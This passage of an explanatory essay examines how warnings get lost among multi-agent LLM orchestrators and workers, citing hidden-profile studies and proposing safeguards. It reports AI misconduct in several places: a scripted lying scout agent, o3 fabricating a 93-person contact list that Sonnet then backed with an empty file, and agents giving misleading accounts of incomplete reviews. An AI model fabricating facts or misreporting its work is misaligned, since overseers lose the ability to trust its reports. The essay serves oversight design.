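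The chart makes the pattern look easier to find than it was, because the person who draws it already knows which two quantities to compare. *Representation and Misrepresentation* disputes Tufte's view that the engineers had the information they needed and merely failed to display it clearly.

An orchestrator may also need details from workers that found no problems. If 19 workers find no mismatches and one finds 40, the orchestrator can look for a cause only if the 19 clean reports identify the accounts those workers copied.

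### A hidden profile with five facts

Psychologists study divided evidence with hidden profiles, group tasks whose right answer depends on facts that only single members hold. The facts that everyone knows favor a wrong answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a small example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know two incriminating facts, I₁ and I₂, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. If all five facts are equally strong, the evidence looks like this:

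| Who | Facts known | Incriminating : exonerating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | I₁, I₂, E₁ | 2 : 1 | Guilty |
| Second person | I₁, I₂, E₂ | 2 : 1 | Guilty |
| Third person | I₁, I₂, E₃ | 2 : 1 | Guilty |
| All three together | I₁, I₂, E₁, E₂, E₃ | 2 : 3 | Not guilty |

A vote would be unanimous and wrong, and giving more weight to confident voters wouldn't help. The group has to combine the evidence instead of the verdicts. Combining verdicts can work when the facts are not divided among the agents. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), six agents sent their judgments to a central agent and could not communicate with one another. In one setting with the old model GPT-3.5, the central agent was right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the six.

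Each person in the guilt example at least knows that the private fact favors the suspect. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives a harder example about an evacuation. One agent knows that the river level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined, so neither agent can tell from its own information that its fact is a warning.

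### Why human groups fail

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities and the others had four each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read about all of A's drawbacks but only two of A's eight attractive qualities, although the four students together had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

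Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions, even though they knew that others in their group might have different information. In the version that favored candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability

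1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member has a 30% chance (*p*) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, so a fact known to only one member is even less likely to come up if it counts against that member's preference.

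A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the basic finding. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The meta-analysis also found that groups decided better when they pooled more of their private facts (r = 0.56), as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* The share of discussion spent on those facts was less strongly related to decision quality (r = 0.25).

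Pooling the facts isn't always enough, however. The psychologists Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information and then a transcript of a discussion that contained all the facts. Most still missed the right answer because they judged the new facts by how well those facts fitted their existing preference. Groups also do worse when they exchange preferences before facts. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, only 7% of such groups found the right answer, compared with 40% of groups that exchanged facts first.

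Repetition can mislead even a person who works alone. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), people listened to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared apartment. Without repetition, they rated applicant D at 60 out of 100 and the weaker applicant B at 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and D's bad points in different voices, B scored 56 and D 55. Listeners who were explicitly warned to disregard repetitions still rated B at 60 and D at 55.

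### Groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a hidden-profile test of several Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favor of the right one. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted.

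In groups running on Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes. For the other models, the figure was 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty came from dividing the facts, not from the decision itself. But the scores don't show how often an agent failed to share a decisive fact and how often the others heard it and voted against it anyway.

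Li and colleagues' HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, helps separate these possibilities. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and rarely with only some, so the size of the gap partly reflects that selection.

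On 18 of the tasks, they compared ordinary discussion with three other arrangements:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share key facts and question the leading option before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

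Both models could combine the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from agents not sharing them. An extra summarizing agent helped Gemini a great deal, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has disclosed. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% when they worked alone with all the facts. Apparently many agents did not follow the instruction fully, or the others did not use what they heard.

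Larger groups also benefited less from discussion, which raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. The tests used only five tasks for each group size from five to seven, so the exact decline is uncertain.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, all of which had to end up with the answer. In one task, for example, each agent holds part of a list of numbers and the team has to find the largest. The simplest tasks suit a central collector, much like an orchestrator. On these, DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open-weight models, had a success rate of 62% but scored 88% on a measure that allowed approximately correct answers.

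Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information and then fail to combine it. The difference between 62% and 88% is rather weak evidence for this, because an answer can be approximately right even if one agent's data never arrived. But combining long lists of numbers is probably harder than combining a dozen sentences about an evacuation, so each diagnosis could be right for its own task.

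The *Silo-Bench* results also give some support to central collection. DeepSeek's success rate on the simplest tasks stayed above 40% even with 100 agents. On tasks where any agent might need data from any other, the rate fell to zero with 50 or more agents.

### What changes when workers can't hear one another

The agents in Anthropic's test and in HiddenBench talked to one another, while an orchestrator's workers usually report only to the orchestrator. This protects them from some group pressure, since a worker that doesn't know what the others think can't drop its finding to go along with the majority.

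But workers also can't discover that their facts are connected. In HiddenBench, agents running on the best models made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me" and asked for missing facts, but a worker that knows only the river level never hears about the dam. Only the orchestrator can see the connection, and only if the workers report both facts or it asks for them.

The probability that all the pieces arrive falls quickly as their number grows. If three workers each independently include their necessary fact 90% of the time, the orchestrator receives all three 73% of the time (0.9³). If each includes its fact half the time, the orchestrator receives all three 12.5% of the time. The lower rate may be more realistic for facts that look trivial on their own, though none of these experiments measures it.

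The orchestrator may also favor what it already believes. It wrote the task descriptions, so the facts that all its workers share are mostly ones it already believed. When 20 reports repeat those facts, it may treat each repetition as further confirmation, as Fiedler's listeners did with the repeated descriptions. It also usually has a plan before the first report arrives, like the people who read the full transcript after forming a preference. These comparisons are with people, and a language model may weigh repeated or unwelcome facts differently.

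The closest HiddenBench arrangement to an orchestrator with complete reports is the one in which every agent discloses all its facts at the start. Its high scores suggest that a capable model would usually connect the facts if the reports contained them. However, the evacuation task has only 11 short facts, far fewer than 20 workers' reports would contain.

In the database example, suppose three workers find the following:

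- The worker copying the database finds 40 records with different totals, all for customers who received an invoice this week.
- The worker adapting the billing program notices that the new database has no field for the loyalty discount, but the program runs without it.
- The worker adapting the mailing program sees that 60,000 customers have joined the loyalty program and will get the discount from their next invoice.

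Together, these findings suggest that the copy has lost the discounts of 60,000 customers, and that the 40 mismatches come from the first of those customers to be invoiced. The old database may hold the only record of the other discounts. But the second finding looks like a technical detail and the third like marketing information. If the workers leave either out of their reports, the orchestrator sees 40 unexplained mismatches and no sign that 60,000 customers are affected. This differs from the loss of a pattern over successive summaries because here each worker reports directly to the orchestrator.

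### Trusting a lone report

An orchestrator that receives an unusual fact still has to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic tested the danger of believing too much. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a simulated world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

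The agent could detect the lies only by noticing that the scouts contradicted one another. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models, a less capable Claude line, fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

This arrangement resembles an orchestrator with workers more closely than the group discussion does, since the scouts report to a single agent. But the agent can catch the liar only because the scouts observe some of the same things. An orchestrator normally gives each worker a different part of the job to avoid duplicating work. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a similar limit in human groups, where members can correct a speaker's mistake about a fact they also know, but not about a fact only the speaker knows. If the copying worker wrongly reported that all totals matched, the other workers'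 reports might not contradict it.

Anthropic points out that the two tests call for opposite adjustments. More suspicion protects an agent from a lying scout but makes it more likely to dismiss the one group member who holds the decisive fact, and more trust has the reverse effect. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but also protect a lone witness.

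A general instruction such as "be more skeptical" does create this conflict, but a model can have both abilities, since Mythos 5 did well on both tests. A reader can also treat a report that others contradict differently from one that others don't mention. In the scout test, other scouts had observed the same route and reported something else, which is a reason to doubt the liar. In a hidden profile, the majority agrees because its members share the same incomplete facts, so their agreement is not independent evidence against the private fact.

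An orchestrator that receives one warning and 19 reassuring reports can check whether any of the other workers examined the same data. If none of them compared the customers' totals, their reports are no reason to doubt the worker that found the 40 mismatches.

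## Whether a single agent would lose less

Giving the whole job to one agent avoids dividing the evidence, but the agent may still lose some of it on a long job. In the hidden-profile tests, single agents with all the facts did far better than groups, though those facts would fit on a page. An agent that copies a database, adapts every program that uses it and then decides whether to switch off the old one may read several hundred thousand tokens. When it decides, it may overlook the 40 mismatches it saw at the start, or compaction may have removed them.

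### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare these two kinds of loss in a simplified mathematical model. They treat a job as a chain of steps, each a single call to a language model. A single agent keeps everything from earlier steps in its context and makes more mistakes as that context grows. These extra mistakes are the attention tax. In a team, each new agent starts with only a summary of the work so far. This keeps its context short, but the summary may omit something the agent needs, and the mistakes this causes are the handoff tax.

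The model expresses both in log-loss. If a step fails with probability ε, its log-loss is g = −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. Log-losses add up along the chain, and a job with a total log-loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G). If c₀ is the length of the task statement, k the number of tokens each step adds and s the length of a summary, the attention tax at step t is

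aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k).

The first term is the log-loss of an agent that has kept its full context for t steps. The second is the log-loss of a fresh agent on its first step after reading a summary.

To measure the attention tax, a researcher runs a single agent on long jobs and records how often its steps fail at each context length. Measuring the handoff tax requires paired runs. An agent does the first part of a job, and the next few steps then run twice, once from the full history and once from a summary. Because the full history also makes the context longer, Anchan and Sen use the first measurement to estimate how much harm the extra length did, and add that amount to the difference in failures between the two runs. The corrected difference is the handoff tax.

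Anchan and Sen compare the handoff tax to a quantity from an earlier proof by Ao and colleagues, I(Y; H | M), where H is the full workspace, M is the summary and Y is the outcome that matters. It measures how much H would still reveal about Y to someone who had already read M. It is zero if the summary contains everything relevant to Y, however short the summary is. They call the connection an analogy because the handoff tax counts a real reader's failures, while the proof assumes an ideal reader.

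Both quantities are averages, so a rare warning barely changes them, however serious it is. Suppose a report says only that a database copy is complete, and one in a hundred copies with such a report has a serious fault that the log would reveal. The log then provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if half of the copies were faulty. The figure would still be 0.08 bits if ignoring the warning would destroy the customers' accounts.

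### A short ledger and a long one

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume that log-loss rises in a straight line with context length, by λ for each token. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the team's advantage on a ledger of L transactions is

D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h),

where h is the handoff tax. The team does better when D is positive. Their illustrative values are λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, with a task statement of 1,000 tokens and a log-loss of 0.002 before any context. They chose these numbers as plausible and did not measure them.

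For a ledger of 10 transactions, D = 9 × (0.010 − 0.0015 − 0.02), or about −0.10, so splitting the work makes the result worse. The single agent gets the whole ledger right 84% of the time and the team 75%. For 50 transactions, D = 49 × (0.050 − 0.0015 − 0.02), or about 1.40. The single agent succeeds only 6% of the time and the team 22%. With these values, the team does better on ledgers of 22 or more transactions.

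Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles five transactions, the team's success rate rises to 41% on the long ledger and roughly equals the single agent's on the short one. If a longer context did not reduce accuracy, the single agent would do at least as well as a team on a ledger of any length.

The model assumes that steps fail independently, that the job succeeds only if every step does, and that both designs get the same amount of thinking per step. It also assumes that a longer context never helps, that a summary's only possible advantage over the full workspace is being shorter, and that every handoff costs the same. The last assumption is doubtful for a chain of summaries, since Liu found a further loss when each note was written from the previous one. The model also counts only failed steps, so if an agent completes its own steps but leaves out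 a warning, the omission counts only if it causes a later step to fail.

The number of agents therefore matters less than it seems. A single agent that clears its context and continues from a summary loses information as a team does in a handoff, so on a long job, compaction gives it some of the weaknesses of a chain of workers.

### Testing the model on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the small model gpt-oss-20b on generated ledgers. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number. For example, an entry might reverse a payment made up to twelve steps earlier, so the agent needed the payment's details from its history or from a note. In the single-agent runs, the agent failed 2.7% of steps when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000.

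In the team, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next. The team got the final balance right more often at every length tested:

| Transactions | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The measurements had implied that the team would win at these lengths. The team was predicted to start winning at 10 transactions, but the experiment included no ledgers short enough to test that threshold. The estimate of the handoff tax was also too imprecise to distinguish the tax from zero.

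The handoffs probably did little harm because the researchers knew what the next agent would need. They told each agent to write down the balance, every open hold on funds and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal went back more than twelve transactions. Nobody could write such a list in advance for an anomaly. The result is therefore good evidence that an overloaded agent loses details it has already seen, but weaker evidence that a team would pass on an unexpected detail.

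A single agent might start neglecting instructions before it gets worse at the work itself. In an earlier test, the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic error rate rose only from 5.5% to 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 replies without that line, 47 still had the right number. The model had neglected an instruction from the beginning of its context. "Report anything you did not expect" is the same kind of instruction, so an overloaded agent might copy a database correctly but fail to mention the mismatches.

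### What comparisons of single agents and teams have found

Published comparisons have conflicting results, partly because many of them let the team use more computing power. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents matched or beat teams in all three model families tested. These questions have short contexts, so a team had little attention tax to avoid. Anchan and Sen note that teams did better than single agents when Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted much of the context.

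In an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen also describe, six systems that automatically design agent teams mostly did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The single-model method also often cost less than a tenth as much. But on a task that hid investors' transactions in long price tables, a team designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. That team used separate agents for each investor and an ordinary program to coordinate them. A scaling study by Kim and colleagues likewise found that additional agents improved performance on some kinds of task but reduced it by up to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

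The most extreme success in dividing work among agents is a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without error. Each agent made a single move and received the position of every disk, so the handoffs lost nothing. Those positions are a short and complete description of the puzzle's state, but a half-finished database migration has no such description.

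Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) is a more recent comparison on practical work. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and leading up to five workers at a time, at two levels of reasoning effort. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed, and the cost is the average per application.

| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as team | Cost alone | Cost as team |
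|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant, and Sol gained more from thinking longer alone than from leading a team. Each setup ran only once. The tests would catch two workers' parts failing to fit together, but not a worker leaving out a warning about something the tests didn't cover.

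### Advice to use fewer workers

Anthropic, which had promoted the orchestrator–worker design, now recommends it more selectively. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to fold many of their workers back into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, a single agent that loaded specialized instructions only when needed often did better than either a team or an agent with one very long prompt, frequently at lower cost. The German site KIberblick reports that one customer measured about twice the speed. Anthropic names none of these customers, so outsiders can't check the comparisons.

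According to the article, companies often give each department its own worker, until the agent system resembles the company's organization chart. This is close to Vaughan's concern, because boundaries that follow departments may separate facts that belong together. Anthropic had earlier recommended dividing work by the information it requires instead of by type of activity. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also test it, because it already has the context behind each choice. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the workers used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

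Anthropic still recommends workers when a long context measurably harms the main agent, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It considers separate context windows most useful when a task produces a lot of irrelevant text and the designer can say clearly what to extract. A designer can do that for a customer's order number, but not when the worker is searching for whatever might be wrong with a database.

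The developers of OpenHands, a framework for programming agents, have argued on both sides. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* drew on experience with the framework to defend single agents when multi-agent systems were fashionable. A later OpenHands post, based on research Neubig co-wrote, recommends switching to the group's multi-agent method, CAID, once a single agent has stalled on a long task, rather than giving that agent a larger budget. Developers can follow both recommendations by starting with one agent and dividing the work only when it gets stuck. But an agent that has missed a warning usually doesn't get stuck, so developers could not use this rule to decide when to divide the work for safety.

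Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues from a single incident that workers are useful mainly because they keep output out of the orchestrator's context, and less because they save time. If so, the same filtering that makes a worker useful can also hide important information. A worker that keeps 50,000 tokens of output from the orchestrator will also keep back the line about the 40 records, unless it recognizes that line as important.

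### Whether better models will remove the problem

Many of the failures in these experiments came from models that are already out of date, and part of the problem will probably disappear as models improve. If models become better at using long contexts, the attention tax will fall, and Anchan and Sen predict that single agents will then be the better choice for longer jobs. Better models should also write fuller task descriptions, notice more anomalies and connect more of the facts they receive, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the hidden-profile test.

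The benefit of a team may already be shrinking for some tasks. According to an article on Glasp, Anthropic's team of research agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal browsing test, and the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance. With the later Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting the agent start workers improved results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The tests differ, so the drop can't be attributed to the model alone. Newer models can also gain more from a team, because a shorter context can help an agent only if it is able to do its part of the task. In the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, the expert-designed team that helped GPT-5 so much raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

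Other losses depend on which text an agent can see. If a worker would write "all records copied" both after a clean copy and after one with 40 mismatches, no orchestrator, however capable, can tell from that sentence which one happened. A better worker might write a different sentence, and a better orchestrator might think to question the worker or open the log. But the orchestrator can do that only if the software gives it access to the worker or to a log that still exists.

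Liu's experiments separate the two factors fairly well. Giving the writer of each note the full record recovered much of the loss without changing the model. Stronger models still lost information, but on harder worlds.

Developers can also share context in only one direction. A forked worker, which LangChain's *Agent Architecture* also describes, would start with the orchestrator's context, including the planned database shutdown, even if the task description didn't mention it. But the orchestrator would still miss a warning that the worker left out of its report.

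A single agent that handled the whole migration would have a much better chance of connecting the 40 mismatches, the missing discount field and the 60,000 loyalty customers, because it could have all three in the same context window. But even if it remembered everything, the manager who approves the shutdown would still be reading its summary, which could be misleading. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents often gave misleading accounts of incomplete reviews when no workers were involved.

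## Design choices that keep dissenting details in view

However many agents a company uses, someone eventually makes a decision from a summary. Designers can't avoid that, but they can choose what accompanies the summary, who else sees the evidence, and which details no agent may rewrite.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has supported two reports that offer guidance on this, both by Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways that agent teams within one organization fail, including communication failures that lose information. It explains how to analyze these risks but proposes no remedies. The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), adds possible remedies and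 covers agents that belong to different organizations.

The companies consulted for the 2026 report rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools. Some had customer-service systems in which one agent passes a request to a specialist, often with the entire original context. Little information can be lost in such a handoff, but this approach is practical only when the context is short.

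The 2026 report leaves the choice of remedies to each organization, and some of the remedies can conflict. It recommends keeping complete logs, but it also suggests shortening the discussion history so that agents don't talk one another into a wrong answer, and giving agents only the data they are allowed to pass on. Either of the last two measures could remove the detail that would have revealed a fault, so an organization that adopts them needs to keep the full version somewhere else.

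### Reports that link to the full record

The worker saves its complete output to a file and returns a short report that links to it, which limits the damage when the report omits something or words it badly. In *The Telephone Game in Your Agent Pipeline*, the software developer Pan describes such a report as an index to the evidence instead of a replacement for it.

The link should be specific, like the evidence field in the longer of the two report formats for the database example. "Full log attached" leaves the orchestrator with perhaps 50,000 tokens to search. It can check the claim by reading a few hundred if the report links to the mismatched totals and to the line of the log where the worker ran the comparison.

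The evidence for links is mixed. Liu's agents played well from their predecessors' full records, and the reviewers tested by Sheshanarayana and Goli recovered most of their lost judgments when they got the hidden details back. But those experiments gave the reader the record directly. Saving the earlier context to a file during compaction brought no consistent improvement. Links will probably work best with a rule about when to follow them, such as requiring the orchestrator to open the evidence for any claim on which an irreversible action depends.

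Storing the files costs little, but they have to be kept until after the decision, and a 30-day deletion rule may remove them too soon. A link can also make a claim look verified when nobody has followed it, so the software should record who opened the file.

### Stored facts that carry their source

Agents that work together for a long time often share notes or files, and a statement can remain in them after the evidence for it is gone. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, while four agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for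 the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

Source tracking labels each stored fact with the agent that wrote it, the evidence for it, the time, and whether the agent observed, inferred or copied it. In the AI Village, such a label would have shown that the file came from Sonnet and that no list supported it. Reid and colleagues also recommend telling agents to give more weight to verified material, but they caution that none of their suggestions for this case is a clean fix.

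In the database example, labels would trace the number 40 to a query, but the word "minor" in "minor mismatches noted" only to the agent that wrote the checklist. Labels can also prevent double counting. If 20 workers repeat a belief that the orchestrator put in their task descriptions, the labels would show one source instead of 20 confirmations.

Labelling each fact with its source works only if the software fills in the labels from its logs, because an agent that writes its own labels can invent a source as easily as a fact. Labels also lengthen every note and can go out of date, since a total that someone verified on Monday may have changed by Friday. Facts inferred from several others are the hardest to label well, because the list of sources grows with each inference.

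### An objection field that later agents can't delete

An objection field protects a warning that some agent has already recognized. Each handoff carries a list of unresolved objections, and the software copies the list forward without letting a model rewrite it. Later agents can add an answer, but they can't change the objection or remove it. In the database example, an entry might look like this:

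```json
{
  "objection": "40 customer totals differ, cause unknown",
  "raised_by": "copying worker",
  "evidence": "mismatched_totals.csv",
  "blocks": "switching off the old database",
  "who_can_close": "finance team",
  "answers": [
    {
      "from": "orchestrator",
      "text": "A second copy has the same 40 totals"
    }
  ],
  "status": "open"
}
```

The orchestrator's answer is weak because a faulty copying program would make the same mistake twice. An ordinary prose summary might have given the next agent only "rechecked, results consistent". The entry lets that agent compare the answer with the objection, and it stays open until the finance team closes it. The program that switches off databases can be set not to run while any entry that blocks the shutdown is open.

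Like other required fields, an objection field also makes gaps visible. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a travel assistant that forwards a request to a booking agent. When the request is in prose, the booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request is a form instead, the agent sees that the departure airport and cabin class are blank and asks for them.

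No experiment described here tests an undeletable objection field as a whole, but two come close. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept more than 90% of constraints through compaction by storing them in a separate list. Sun, Wang and colleagues found that restoring all the parts of a blocker stopped the forbidden actions they had observed. Neither tested whether a worker would fill in the field.

Strict formats also cause failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the CrewAI framework where a manager agent sent structured data to software that expected plain text. A mismatch like this at least produces an error that a developer can see. It is harder to deal with an objection that only one person can close, because it can block a job for days while that person is away. Unless the company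 has a deputy with the same authority, it will soon give the orchestrator a way to override the field.

NASA waived its launch constraint six times in a row, which shows how such an override can end. An objection field should therefore keep every waiver next to the objection, along with the number of earlier waivers, so that a reader can tell the sixth waiver from the first.

### A route around the orchestrator

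The designs so far depend on the orchestrator to read what it receives. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Reinartz decided not to report Thiokol's concerns to the next level of management, and the officials who made the final decision never heard of them. An escalation route would let a worker send a warning directly to a person or to a second agent. The orchestrator could receive a copy and reply to it but couldn't withdraw the warning.

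This matters most when the orchestrator's own plan is wrong. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. A worker that doubts the plan but can report only to the planner has to convince the agent that made the mistake.

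OpenAI's software interface for agent teams already includes an action for sending a message to another running agent. Reaching a person requires more, such as a monitored queue and someone on duty with the power to act. Reid and colleagues say that human reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause the work or undo its steps, because otherwise they can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene.

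There is little direct evidence on how worker agents would use a route for escalating problems to a second agent. A worker that knows only its own part of a job may escalate things that the orchestrator could explain in a sentence. A company could reduce this by letting workers escalate only problems that affect an irreversible action, but workers would then need to know which actions are irreversible. The second agent also needs its own access to the evidence. If it asks the orchestrator for background and receives a reassuring summary, it is relying on the agent it is supposed to check, as NASA's safety staff relied on the organization they were checking.

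### An independent reader of the logs

If a worker never recognizes an anomaly, it won't fill in an objection field or escalate anything, but a second agent may still find the anomaly by reading the full log. After the work is finished, a program picks some of the logs for review, so that the orchestrator has no say in the choice. The second agent reads each of these logs before it sees the worker's report, lists whatever looks unexpected, and then compares its list with the report.

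This order keeps the worker's conclusion from shaping what the reader looks for. The instructions matter too. Mohammadi's model found more faults when it had to check every step. The reader should also be able to query the finished database, because some facts never enter the log.

Using a different model for the reader helps less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, chance alone would produce agreement in a third of such cases, so the models shared errors considerably more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

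An ordinary log shows what an agent did but often not how it understood its instructions. Reid and colleagues suggest recording both the message and what each agent inferred from it. If the agent preparing the shutdown had recorded that it took "Finance to review" to mean that the review could happen afterwards, a reader would know exactly where the requirement turned into a caveat. These records aren't fully reliable, because a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the reasons for its actions.

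Even a sample of logs is a lot to read, since five logs of 50,000 tokens each are more than three times the total length of 50 reports of 1,500 tokens each. The reader may also have to piece together one decision from several agents' logs because, as O'Reilly notes, audit trails tend to fragment across agents and services.

### Measuring the loss in a working system

A company can find out which of these designs it needs by planting an anomaly and tracing it. In the database example, an engineer could change 40 totals in a test copy, run the whole migration 100 times and record how far the warning gets. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

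| Stage | Runs | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The mismatches appear in the worker's log | 96 | |
| The worker's report mentions them | 70 | 73% |
| The orchestrator's instructions mention them | 55 | 79% |
| The shutdown waits | 30 | 55% |

If every worker that saw the mismatches reported them, and the same share of warnings survived each later step, the shutdown would be delayed in about 41 runs. If instead every warning that reached the orchestrator's instructions stopped the shutdown, it would be delayed in 55. The company should therefore start by adding a check before the shutdown, even though the warning was lost between the log and the report in 26 runs. It also needs to test runs without a planted fault to measure how often the shutdown is delayed unnecessarily.

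The planted fault has to resemble real ones. Forty totals of exactly zero would be easier to notice than forty that are a few dollars off, so a test using zeros would make the system look better than it is. Even with a realistic fault, 30 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 40%.

Reid and colleagues recommend a similar test for human overseers, inserting known errors into the requests for approval and counting how many the overseers catch. The company can also use real past cases, which reviewers first judge with plenty of time. It then compares those judgments with what overseers catch under a normal workload.

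Another method is to question the receiving agent after the handoff about details the sender had. A tester might ask, "What has to happen before anyone can switch off the old database?" If the orchestrator knew the answer and the next agent doesn't, the handoff lost that detail. Pan recommends asking about qualifications as well as facts, since a summary often keeps a fact and drops the conditions attached to it. The tester should question a copy of the agent, because the question could remind the agent of the requirement and change what it does next. A correct answer shows only that the agent has the information, and the blocker experiment showed that agents can know about a condition and still ignore it.

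The most direct test is to run the next step many times from the summary and many times from the full record, then compare the decisions. If the agent delays the shutdown much more often with the full record, the summary left out something that mattered. To find out what, the tester can add one missing sentence to the summary and run the step again. Equal results don't prove that the summary was complete, because a long record makes an agent less accurate, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra detail.

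When a real job goes wrong, an investigator can work backwards to the last point where the necessary information existed. Pan finds that this is often impossible because teams save what each agent wrote but not the text it received. Pan also reports that most of the loss usually happens at one or two handoffs, typically where the only instruction was to summarize the findings. This is one developer's experience, but a team could quickly check whether it holds for their own system by planting an anomaly and seeing where it gets lost.

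### When people can't read the task description

Tracing a warning requires readable logs, and OpenAI's Codex, a widely used coding tool, has made part of its logs unreadable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex began encrypting the orchestrator's instructions to its workers in early June 2026, leaving a string of meaningless characters in the session history in place of each task description. In *Regression*, a bug report on the public page for Codex's code, Remizov (2026) traces the change to a June 5 update.

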